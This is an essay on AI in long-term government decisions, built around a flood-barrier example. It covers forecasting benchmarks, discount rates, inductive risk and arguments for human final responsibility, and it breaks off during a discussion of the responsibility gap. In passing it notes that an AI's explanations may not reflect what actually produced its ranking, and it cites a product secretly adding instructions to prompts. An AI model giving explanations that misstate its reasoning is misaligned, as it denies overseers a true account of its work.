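Suppose the flood ministry asks a language model to answer as Amina, who lives behind the barrier in 2100, and it writes a plea for an 8-metre design. An official then adds to the prompt that Amina pays high taxes because the city is still repaying its debt for the barrier. The model's next answer may well favour 6 metres. Nobody from 2100 chose either prompt, so the ministry has learned only what its own assumptions imply. Treating the answer as evidence of what Amina wants, or counting it as her vote, would in effect give her say to whoever wrote the prompt.

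A human commissioner for future generations has no mandate from the future either, so the problem of authorisation is not peculiar to AI. But she is accountable to a living parliament, which appoints her, can question her about her reasons and can dismiss her. A ministry could get closer to this accountability with Amina by publishing the prompts and having a named official present the argument as their own. It would still be misleading to record the exercise as a consultation with future residents.

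A simulated resident such as Amina could be helpful if used modestly. Officials could check for losses they had overlooked by simulating several residents with conflicting interests, without believing that any of the simulations is accurate. The usual test of a forecast, whether it comes true, doesn't apply to this kind of foresight.

### How good are AI forecasts?

When the minister asks how likely something is, the answer can be right or wrong, and its accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score. The score is the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

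Suppose a forecaster estimates each autumn how likely it is that storms will close the port that winter.

| Forecast | Score if the port closes | Score if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

If the port closes in four winters out of five, a forecaster who says 80% every time has an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. One who says 99% every time averages about 0.20, because the one miss in five adds a large penalty. Someone who knows nothing about the port can get 0.25 by always saying 50%.

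ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses this kind of score to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. Software generates its "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern one-off events. The two types count equally. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that the systems cannot have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet when the systems make their forecasts.

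Superforecasters were more accurate than AI models for some time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a lead of 0.017, which is the lead a forecaster who always gave the true probability would have over one who was 13 percentage points off on every question. The institute expected the gap to close in November 2026.

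The gap between AI systems and superforecasters seems to have closed earlier. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters it for relevance. Several language models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and sets the final forecast. The superforecasters were still ahead of this system, but if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would give the superforecasters a lead at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). On market questions the system ranked above the median superforecaster forecast, which no AI system had done before.

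The institute acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. It last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the newest systems and the superforecasters have answered no questions in common, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating account for much of their accuracy. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasts, but its objection is fair.

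The leading systems may mostly copy the market. They can see the current market price when they answer a market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found none that reliably beat the price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters didn't either. A system that repeats the market still gives good advice about next month's interest rates. But there is no market price for a flood in 2075, so a system that depends on prices would lack its best source on the kind of question the minister needs help with.

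Live contests avoid the old human baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has a team of ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as AI systems, or bots. Its spring 2026 tournament had 99 shared questions, all resolved between January and May. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points a question, which was not statistically significant. Their lead had been 20 points in mid-2025. Good Judgment's remark that Metaculus professionals had won every contest "by a large margin" was therefore already out of date. The bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though the samples were small.

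*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer tournament. The top four individual forecasters were all people. A combined forecast from all 274 bots did far worse than the team of ten, so a ministry would gain nothing by simply buying more bots.

In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. The questions, which included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, all resolved within four months.

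On questions like these, AI systems are about as good as the best people and much cheaper. The Hindustan Times compares more than $10,000 and a week for a human superforecast with a few dollars and ten minutes for one from the company FutureSearch. Governments have begun to use these systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions that Mantic, another forecasting firm, has worked for the British government. People can also make the forecasts themselves with AI's help. Pérez-Ortiz cites research in which forecasters' accuracy improved by 23% when they had a language model as an assistant, though she adds that other studies were less encouraging.

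### From months to decades

These contests don't test forecasts over decades. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and that these lean towards the shortest horizons. The best evidence about forecasting over longer periods is about human forecasters.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) evaluated forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated the chance of various changes within 5, 10 and 25 years, so the last of these periods ended in 2022. The study focused on national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, both of which change slowly. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to borders. Accuracy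 tended to fall over longer periods, though at different rates for different subjects.

In some subjects, then, knowledge can still improve forecasts many years ahead, which counts against the view that long-range forecasting is hopeless. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving topics to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. A commentary on the study, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, describes even these forecasts as medium-term, and the barrier should last four times as long as the period covered by the longest one.

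Rare events also make good scores easy to get. Suppose that 2 countries in 100 will change their borders over 25 years. A forecaster who gives every country a 2% chance gets a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks much better than the superforecasters' 0.08 on ForecastBench, even though he has no idea which two countries will change. A flood model could also earn an excellent score by giving every year a tiny chance of disaster, so the minister should ask whether it gives dangerous years and places a higher chance than safe ones.

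Skill at forecasting months ahead might still carry over to forecasting decades ahead, since both benefit from careful reasoning about probabilities. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Good short-range forecasters therefore probably keep some advantage at longer ranges. The study doesn't show how much of that advantage remains for forecasts 50 years ahead, and there are several reasons to doubt that anyone can find out soon.

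One difficulty in judging reliability is that few long-range forecasts have resolved. Metaculus could not tell from 99 questions whether its professional forecasters or the bots were better. A ministry that set 99 questions today with a 25-year horizon would have to wait until 2051 for results, which would be just as inconclusive, and by then nobody would be using the same AI system. The questions would also not be independent, because one large event can affect many of them at once. The breakup of the Soviet Union, three years after the 1988 forecasts, changed many borders. Old predictions are a poor substitute because many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, adds that even a precise prediction may become impossible to check if agencies stop collecting the relevant data.

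Ideally, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers would instead remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and have it forecast events that have already happened. It is hard to make sure that the system doesn't know about them. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, since those claims came from tests on past events, where information about the results can leak in.

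Structural change also makes forecasts less reliable. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances. This works as long as the process that produced those past events continues. Astral Codex Ten argues that it has failed for progress in AI itself, which both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. Some experts think this may be one large correlated error and expect forecasters to recover, but the minister must decide before anyone knows whether they are right. Over a century, the city's economy and perhaps its system of government could change just as much, and the model's records would then describe conditions that no longer hold.

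The problem affects some parts of her briefing more than others. The sea-level projection is based on physics, while the number of people behind the barrier in 2100 depends on births, migration and planning decisions that nobody has made yet. She could reasonably rely on the sea-level projection much further ahead than the population estimate, and a single confidence rating for the whole briefing would hide that difference.

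Forecasts can also change what they predict. Pérez-Ortiz worries about self-fulfilling forecasts. If the ministry announces that the port district will be safe and busy by 2060, developers may build there because of the announcement, and the forecast comes true. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. If a model gives a 40% chance of a serious flood by 2060 and the city builds a barrier in response, there may be no flood, and the forecast will look like a false alarm even though it led the city to protect itself.

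The minister needs to compare how likely a flood is if she builds with how likely it is if she doesn't. AI seems to be weaker at such conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the article thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best people.

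Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Governments tend to build high barriers where they expect the worst storms, so the forecast chance of a flood may be higher for a city that builds a high barrier than for one that builds a low barrier, even if high barriers reduce flooding. To learn what a barrier does, she needs a comparison in which everything else stays the same. Astral Codex Ten describes researchers who are studying this problem with a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again.

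The ministry will see the future with the barrier or without it, but never both, so one side of the comparison will always be a forecast. The modellers should at least include the condition in the published figure, as in "40% by 2060 if nobody builds". Otherwise, if the barrier is built and the city is dry in 2060, it will look as if they exaggerated, and the next minister may cut the maintenance budget.

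## Which parts of a long-term decision can analysis not settle?

Even if every forecast in the minister's briefing is accurate, including the 40% chance of a serious flood by 2060 if nothing is built, she still has to decide how much a loss in a hundred years should count against a tax bill this year. Measurements of the sea and the city cannot settle that. The AI system will usually have assumed an answer already, because it cannot rank the designs without one.

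### What a distant flood is worth today

Analysts compare costs and benefits at different dates by using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce future amounts. At a rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of

PV = B / (1 + r)ᵗ

Suppose that building the barrier 8 metres high instead of 6 would cost an extra £100 million now and prevent £1 billion of damage in 100 years. At a discount rate of 1%, preventing that damage is worth about £370 million today, so the extra height looks well worth building. If only the discount rate changes, to 3.5%, the benefit falls to about £32 million, less than a third of the extra cost.

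The reversal doesn't need a full century. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* describes a policy that costs £100 a year for five years and, starting fifty years later, returns £100 a year for 15 years. Its benefits come to 1.17 times its costs at a rate of 1.4%, but only 0.44 times at 3.5% and 0.18 times at 5%. (The costs in that table seem to include a sixth payment. With five, the ratios would be about 1.40, 0.52 and 0.21, so the verdict would still change.)

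### Facts and ethics in the Ramsey formula

Many governments and economists justify their discount rate with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, or how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later. The growth rate, g, is how fast consumption per person will rise. The weight on inequality, μ, is how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. Multiplying μ by g gives the discount applied to future people's benefits on the grounds that they will be richer than the taxpayers who pay for the barrier.

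The best-known dispute about these terms concerned climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government called for deep and early cuts in emissions, while the American economist William Nordhaus favoured a slower start. Much of their disagreement came from using different discount rates.

| | δ | μ | g | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

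Preventing £1 billion of flood damage in 100 years is worth about £249 million now at Stern's discount rate and less than £5 million at Nordhaus's. Growth is the only input to these rates that is a plain question of fact, and it explains little of the gap, since Stern's rate would have risen only to 2.1% if he had used Nordhaus's growth figure.

Stern thought people should not count for less just because they are born later. He set δ just above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and his value of 0.1% a year implies about a 10% chance of extinction over a century. Ramsey had called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in 1928. But the economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that, in a simple economy where savings earn 4% a year, Stern's values for δ and μ would require people today to save 97.5% of their income for their descendants.

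Nordhaus chose values that fitted the returns people earn on investments. If the ministry could invest its £100 million at 5.5%, the fund would be worth about £21 billion after a century, 21 times the cost of the £1 billion flood. This is a serious argument against the extra height, but it works only if somebody sets up the fund and every government for a hundred years leaves it alone. Otherwise the residents get neither the money nor the protection. Even though the returns are facts, using the behaviour of today's savers to decide how much the residents of the next century matter is a moral choice.

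A minister who cares a great deal about inequality will discount the future more heavily if she expects it to be richer, but will give future losses more weight if she expects it to be poorer. With δ at 0.5%, μ at 1.25 and consumption falling by 1% a year, the discount rate is −0.75%, and £1 billion of damage in 100 years counts as more than £2 billion today.

### What the British government does

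British departments must follow the Green Book, HM Treasury's manual for comparing the costs and benefits of public spending. Until the autumn of 2026, its main discount rate was 3.5%. This was the sum of 0.5% for time preference, 2% for growth (with μ at 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk. The rate fell to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, and since 2018 HM Treasury had limited these calculations to 125 years. If the minister moved the port inland instead of building a barrier, the calculation would therefore have left out any benefit in year 126.

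The rate falls over time because growth is uncertain. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3.5%. The £1 billion is then worth either £370 million or £32 million, which averages about £201 million. A single rate of 1.6% gives the same answer, although the average of the two rates is 2.25%. Over ten years the equivalent single rate is 2.2%. It moves closer to the lower rate over longer periods, because the higher rate reduces the benefit to almost nothing and so adds little to the average. This averaging makes sense when the uncertainty is about a fact such as growth. If 1% and 3.5% came from rival moral views, averaging would be a compromise between those views, and choosing that compromise is also a moral decision.

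In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, commissioned by the Treasury, the economists Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended lower rates. They cut expected growth to 1.5%, raised μ to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5% for the risk of rare economic disasters, which gives 0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5%, or 1.875%. After comparing this with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, they settled on 2%. They then added 1%, to reach 3%, because most public projects bring their largest benefits when society is already doing well. They recommended 2.5% from year 31, 2.25% from year 76, and a separate analysis of people's welfare for anything beyond 125 years.

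The Treasury announced the cut to 3% in September 2026. Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury wanted to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing". The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the new rate in the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

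Under the old rates, preventing £1 billion of damage in 100 years was worth about £51 million. Under the rates Freeman and Groom recommended for standard projects, it would be worth about £78 million, still too little to justify spending £100 million on the extra height. But they also proposed an exception for "social insurance", meaning projects that help most when society as a whole is in trouble, such as preparing for pandemics. Their rates for these start at 1.5% and fall to 0.75%, which would make the same benefit worth about £339 million.

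The minister's recommendation could therefore depend on whether the barrier counts as social insurance. A flood in one city may do little harm to the national economy, which weakens the case, but the barrier might qualify if a flood could close the country's main port for a year. Under the proposal, a department would have to persuade the Treasury to allow an exception. If an AI system classified the barrier as a standard project by default, it would decide the question before anyone had argued for an exception.

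HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), updated in October 2026, states that it "does not set these objectives or make policy decisions". That is formally correct, and ministers did at least approve the new main discount rate openly. But the officials who apply the rate can easily forget that it contains a moral judgement. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Stuart Mealing, who serves on a committee that evaluates treatments for rare diseases, says that people outside economics often treat discounting as "a bit of a dry mathematical constant in a spreadsheet". He says it underlies every trade-off in his committee's meetings.

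### Catastrophe, irreversible loss and whose losses count

A 10% chance of losing £1 billion and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing £1 trillion have the same expected loss, £100 million. A system that ranks designs by expected loss will rate them equally bad. The minister may reasonably pay more to prevent the second, because that loss would ruin the country. Freeman and Groom's lower rate for social insurance reflects part of this concern, since money is worth more to people a disaster has made poor. She still has to judge how far to trust a probability as small as 1 in 10,000 and how much to spend to avoid the worst case.

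Giving small chances full weight can also lead to extreme conclusions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp criticise longtermism, which they define as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions. If analysts multiply even a 1% chance of human extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, the result outweighs anything that affects only people alive today, including violations of their rights. Müller and Spielkamp also object that such probabilities are expert opinions rather than observed frequencies. This objection is weaker, because a standard version of decision theory, developed by Leonard Savage in the 1950s, uses personal probabilities, and ministers have to make decisions about unprecedented risks. The first objection identifies a real choice. The minister can maximise expected value, cap the influence of very unlikely outcomes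 or refuse to trade basic rights against them, and she cannot determine which is right from a flood model.

Irreversible losses raise a different problem, part of which is technical. Freeman and Groom recommend handling that part with "real options" analysis, which puts a value on keeping choices open. Suppose that for £20 million the ministry can give the 6-metre barrier foundations strong enough for 8 metres. Engineers could then add the extra height later for £120 million if the sea rises quickly, which has a 30% chance. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is £20 million + (0.3 × £120 million), or £56 million. Building the extra height now would cost £100 million, so the option to wait is worth £44 million.

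No such calculation can show whether money could make up for losing the salt marsh beside the estuary. If money could, a large enough gain elsewhere would justify destroying the marsh; otherwise, the ministry needs a limit rather than a price. Freeman and Groom mention a compromise for biodiversity, in which analysts use the cost of meeting a legal target as the price. That price depends on the target Parliament chose, even though it looks like economic data.

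The choice of design also depends on whose losses count, and by how much. Suppose one route for the barrier would prevent £100 million of damage to an expensive marina, and another would prevent £60 million of damage to a housing estate where people earn half as much. A simple comparison favours the marina. But if μ is 1.25, each pound lost on the estate counts for 2.4 times as much, so protecting the estate is worth about £143 million. Freeman and Groom found that departments use such weights inconsistently, and want departments to apply them routinely. Even a weighted comparison leaves out wildlife and a village outside the barrier where the water may rise, unless someone includes them.

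The ministry could ask residents to rank the designs and have an AI system combine the rankings. As Bellenguez and colleagues point out, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. An analyst has to choose a method, such as awarding points for each position or holding two rounds of voting, and different methods can produce different winners. Bellenguez and colleagues also warn that when analysts and decision-makers divide responsibility, each may think a difficult question is for the other to answer. This could easily happen with the choice of method, since the minister will probably think it is technical and the analyst may assume she approved it.

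### How much evidence is enough?

People make value judgements when they decide what scientific results are worth. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists also make them earlier, when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence.

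Suppose that making the barrier higher would help only if the sea rises by more than a metre, when it would prevent losses worth £5 billion in today's money. The extra height costs £100 million, so on expected value it is worth building if the chance of such a rise is above 2% (£100 million divided by £5 billion). The modelled chance is 4%. But to keep briefings short, the modelling team has told the AI system to leave anything below 5% out of the summary. The minister therefore reads that no serious rise is expected, and the team's cutoff determines the height of the barrier.

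In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they announce a conclusion. In one of her cases, pathologists studying dioxin, a toxic pollutant, disagreed about which slides of rats' livers showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes needless regulation more likely, while leaving them out makes it more likely that people stay exposed to a poison. Somebody in the flood ministry must similarly decide whether a strange reading from a tide gauge is a fault or a record storm. The people who train a model also decide how heavily to penalise its errors. A common method penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, even though underestimating the sea level could lead to deaths, while overestimating it would only waste concrete.

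Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists needn't accept or reject anything because they can report probabilities and let others act on them. A scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the claim that the probability is 4%, and that claim could be wrong too.

Gregor Betz gave a more developed reply in 2013, arguing that scientists can qualify their findings until no reasonable person would doubt them. They can give a range instead of a single figure, describe an outcome as possible instead of likely, or state the assumptions on which a result depends. An analyst might report that if emissions follow a certain path and the ice sheets behave as they do in a certain model, the sea will rise by 60 to 110 centimetres. This statement can be practically certain even though the rise is not, so the analyst does not have to weigh the consequences of being wrong. The minister can then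 decide which assumptions to plan for.

Betz's approach works well for a discount rate, which is one number that an analyst can state and change, but less well for the thousands of small choices that Douglas described. A report that listed how a system handled every gauge reading would be too long to use, so someone would have to shorten it. Heavy qualification can also make a finding useless. "The sea may rise" is beyond doubt but doesn't help the minister decide how high to build. At some point an analyst has to judge that a claim is certain enough to state without qualification, and Rudner's argument applies to that judgement. Still, a report that states its most important assumptions leaves the minister far more to decide than one that hides them all.

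### A recommendation or a table

An AI system could tell the minister to build to 6 metres. Following Betz, it could instead give her a table of what the extra £100 million would buy under different discount rates.

| Discount rate | Value today of preventing £1 billion of damage in 100 years | Build the extra height? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | £370 million | Yes |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | £339 million | Yes |
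| Stern, 1.4% | £249 million | Yes |
| Freeman and Groom, standard project | £78 million | No |
| Official rates before October 2026 | £51 million | No |
| 3.5% throughout | £32 million | No |
| Nordhaus, 5.5% | £5 million | No |

The table is better because it shows the minister that the answer depends on a choice she can make and defend. But whoever selects the rows can still influence her, because a busy minister may well count them as votes, which they are not. Here four of the seven rows are against the extra height. An analyst might reasonably remove the two rows based on the old 3.5% rate because it is out of date. Every figure would still be correct, but three of the remaining five rows would favour building.

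She could avoid some of this by asking for the break-even rate, at which the decision changes. For the extra height it is about 2.3%, so she should build if she thinks a lower rate is right. That figure does not depend on anyone's selection of rows. With several disputed assumptions there is no single break-even figure, but she or her critics in parliament could list the combinations they want to see before anyone runs the model. An AI system can calculate a hundred combinations almost as easily as one. But AI can also make selection harder to notice, because a language model trained mostly on documents from before October 2026 may well use 3.5% unless someone specifies another rate.

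All seven rows also share assumptions that the table doesn't test, such as the £1 billion of damage and the choice between only two heights. Adding more discount rates would make the analysis look more thorough without exposing any of these.

Freeman and Groom would instead stop departments from testing alternative discount rates, because they think a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect several generations, they also want analysts to publish the undiscounted benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. A department that could choose between rates would be tempted to pick the one that favoured its own project, and for hundreds of small schemes this is probably a decisive reason to use a single rate. The argument is weaker for a flood barrier meant to last a century, and Freeman and Groom themselves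 want a fuller analysis of welfare for the largest and longest projects. The minister could report the official result alongside the discount rate at which the project breaks even, which would keep projects comparable and show how close the decision was.

### False precision

A figure such as £78 million is less certain than it looks. Freeman and Groom warn that errors in the discount rate compound over time. Their welfare model supported adding a risk premium of 0.5% to the rate, while their evidence from financial markets suggested 1.9%. They chose 1%. Had they used 0.5%, preventing the £1 billion of damage would be worth about £127 million, and the extra height would pass the test. At 1.9% it would be worth about £32 million. Uncertainty about the risk premium is therefore enough to reverse the recommendation, even if everyone accepts the forecast of damage.

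Müller and Spielkamp argue that mathematical treatment of the far future conceals ignorance and appeals to powerful decision-makers because it looks clear. It also favours whatever is easy to count, such as the cost of concrete, over losses like the break-up of a neighbourhood that has to move. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* records similar concerns that, in short-range decisions, officials put too much emphasis on the ratio of benefits to costs.

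The minister would still face these choices if she refused to use numbers. If she ignores damage after 2100 because nobody can estimate it properly, she in effect values it at zero, and no one can see that she did. A committee can at least challenge a stated rate of 3%. Müller and Spielkamp do not reject quantitative methods either, provided analysts state the methods' limits and don't let the numbers obscure questions of rights and justice. For the barrier, an honest summary might be that the extra height is worth between £5 million and £370 million, that most of this range comes from disagreement about what people today owe to later generations, and that the figures leave out the marsh.

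## Why should final responsibility stay with people?

Somebody still has to make the value judgements behind the flood barrier. People often argue that the minister should make them, rather than an AI system, because an AI system cannot be responsible and so a person must be.

Even if AI systems cannot be responsible for decisions, it does not follow that people must be. Whether an AI system can be responsible depends on what such systems are like, but that alone does not settle how a society ought to arrange its decisions. A storm cannot be responsible for the damage it causes either, and we don't infer from this that some person must be.

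Most philosophers accept that AI systems can't bear responsibility. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, points out that blame usually requires an agent to know that its action could do harm, and to intend that harm or be reckless about it. He doubts that robots have such mental states or are sensitive to moral reasons. A minority disagrees. Christian List, for example, has argued that some AI systems could bear a form of responsibility, much as organised groups can. But even if List is right, that wouldn't mean a ministry should let an AI system choose the height of a barrier.

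The claim that a person should have final responsibility therefore needs its own arguments, and six support it. A person has final responsibility when she makes the decision and must answer for it, however much analysis she used.

### Authorisation and answerability

The argument from authorisation concerns where power comes from.

1. Nobody should impose large and lasting risks on other people without power that those people, or their representatives, granted and can withdraw.
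2. A minister holds power of this kind, and an AI system does not.
3. So the minister should settle the height of the barrier.

Parliament could make the second premise false by passing a law that makes the flood model's ranking binding, and it could repeal the law if the results were bad. The model's authority would then have a democratic source. The argument therefore shows only that people must decide whether to hand decisions over, not that a person must take every decision. That still rules out letting authority drift to software without a vote.

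Even a lawful transfer may have a drawback. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracies start to break down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" because they feel that their contribution doesn't matter. She thinks citizens might stop seeing their society's choices as their own if software worked out people's preferences from their data and acted on them.

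The argument from authorisation is somewhat weaker over a century, because the residents of 2100 have authorised neither the minister nor the AI system. They can elect a government that reverses her policy, but the concrete structure in the estuary will already have been built.

Answerability is about reasons.

1. People whom a decision affects have a right to reasons for it, from someone whom they or their representatives can question.
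2. Answering in this sense means standing by the reasons, and changing course if they turn out to be bad.
3. A person can do this, and an AI system cannot.
4. So a person should take the decision and answer for it.

A committee can hold a minister to the reasons she gives in public when she makes her next decision, even if those reasons are poor or insincere. A language model can answer as many questions as the committee asks, perhaps more clearly than the minister could, and this might help the committee understand the projections. But its answers may not describe what actually produced the ranking, and it has no position to give up if the committee finds the reasoning bad.

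Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, treats giving reasons as the core of responsibility. On her account, people must be able to justify what they do to everyone it may affect, whether or not those people ever ask, and others can demand the justification on their behalf. A committee member can therefore ask the minister, on the day she signs, how she would justify her decision to a tenant behind the barrier in 2100. Her reasons, evidence and rejected options already exist that day. The delay before the flood doesn't weaken this argument, which makes it the most secure of the six for long-term decisions.

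Naming a minister as the person responsible isn't enough. Buddeberg says that a person who supervises an AI system must understand its proposals and how it works, be able to weigh the moral and legal considerations, and have time to do so. If nobody understands how the system reached its result, the minister can explain only why she used the system.

### Sanction and correction

The argument from sanction starts from a fact about human motives.

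1. People take more care when carelessness could cost them something.
2. A minister can lose her office or her reputation, and a court can imprison her for a crime. An AI system has nothing to lose in the same sense.
3. So decisions should rest with people.

Engineers can retrain an AI system or switch it off, and retraining may correct its behaviour even if it doesn't fear punishment. So the lack of sanctions doesn't prove that the system will be careless. The argument about sanctions applies better to the people around the system. If everyone agrees that the software made the decision, ministers and suppliers have one less reason to check it.

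The argument from sanction also weakens more than the others the further off the consequences are. Suppose the minister orders the cheap barrier, which has a 1 in 100 chance of overtopping each year, and dies 20 years after it opens. The chance that it overtops in her lifetime is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, compared with 63% over the century. If it does fail within the century, the chance that the first failure comes after her death is about 71%. Parliament can still punish her promptly for misleading it or ignoring her engineers, but it would be punishing her for how she made the decision rather than for the flood.

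The argument from correction looks at what happens after the signature.

1. Some long-range decisions will turn out to be wrong, or will stop being right as conditions change.
2. Putting them right requires someone with a duty to notice and the authority to reopen the decision.
3. An AI system may detect the problem, but it has no such authority of its own.
4. So every long-term decision needs a named human owner.

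Foundations strong enough to let a flood barrier be raised later are useful only if somebody monitors the sea level and can get the money for the extra height approved. Software would probably do the monitoring better, because people retire or lose interest. Parliament could also pass a law that released the money automatically once the sea reached a set level, but the law would cover only changes that legislators had imagined. If the port has closed by 2060, for example, somebody has to ask whether the city still needs a higher barrier.

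An office can stay responsible for a decision for a century, longer than any individual could, if each holder takes over the duty from the last. If they do, the argument for leaving final responsibility with people grows stronger with time, because more will have changed since the decision was made.

### Dignity and power

Susienka's main argument would apply even if AI systems always agreed with human experts.

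1. People whose lives a decision may change deserve recognition as individuals of equal moral worth.
2. Recognising them in this way means that someone makes the decision their own, aware of what it will do to those people.
3. An AI system cannot do this.
4. So in at least some high-stakes cases, people have a right to a human decision.

She calls this "bearing the moral weight". To support the third premise, she argues that AI systems lack self-consciousness and the vulnerability from which human compassion grows. Her main examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to a particular defendant or patient. She objects to a system that would judge her by her postcode and statistics about people like her.

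This argument applies less well to the barrier. Nobody can know the residents of 2100 as individuals, so the minister too must rely on statistics about them, and they will probably never learn whether the choice troubled her. The argument is stronger for people alive today. If the barrier will push floodwater towards a village outside it, the villagers can reasonably expect to hear this from someone who has faced what she is asking of them. They might still prefer a correct automated decision to a mistaken human one. Susienka's argument doesn't show that they would be wrong, only that automating the decision involves a loss that somebody has to weigh against any gain in accuracy.

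She also thinks that people who hand over hard judgements become worse at making them and stop questioning the rules they apply. An official who has to tell the villagers that their risk is within the 1 in 1,000 standard may start to wonder whether the standard is fair. A program won't flag this concern unless someone designed it to. Later generations do benefit from this questioning, since they inherit the standard.

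The argument from power is about the people behind the system.

1. Whoever builds or configures an AI system chooses its data, its aims and the errors it should avoid.
2. If officials routinely follow its advice, those choices largely determine what happens.
3. The people who made them usually hold no public office, and the people affected cannot question or remove them.
4. So officials should keep the final decision, or power will pass to people who are not accountable for it.

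Susienka gives the example of a bank whose software is meant to avoid every risky borrower. The software may turn away many reliable borrowers, because accuracy was never its main goal. Developers can also change results without intending to. In 2024, Google's Gemini image generator was adding hidden instructions to users' requests so that its pictures would show a diverse range of people, which Google hoped would avoid offensive stereotypes. When asked for German soldiers in 1943, it produced a racially mixed group.

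Buddeberg emphasises that this power is concentrated in a few mostly American companies, which control much of the data processing AI depends on. A ministry that has used one firm's flood model for forty years may no longer employ anyone who could replace or check it, so this argument also gets stronger with time.

The argument for keeping final responsibility with people doesn't depend on any theory about machine minds, and would apply equally to a large spreadsheet. But requiring a person to sign off achieves less than the argument's conclusion suggests. A minister who has the final say but only one AI supplier gains little. She would gain more by owning the model or making the supplier publish its settings.

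### The responsibility gap

All six arguments depend on there being somebody who can fairly be held responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.

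The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the user along with the instructions. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't normally expect candles to explode.

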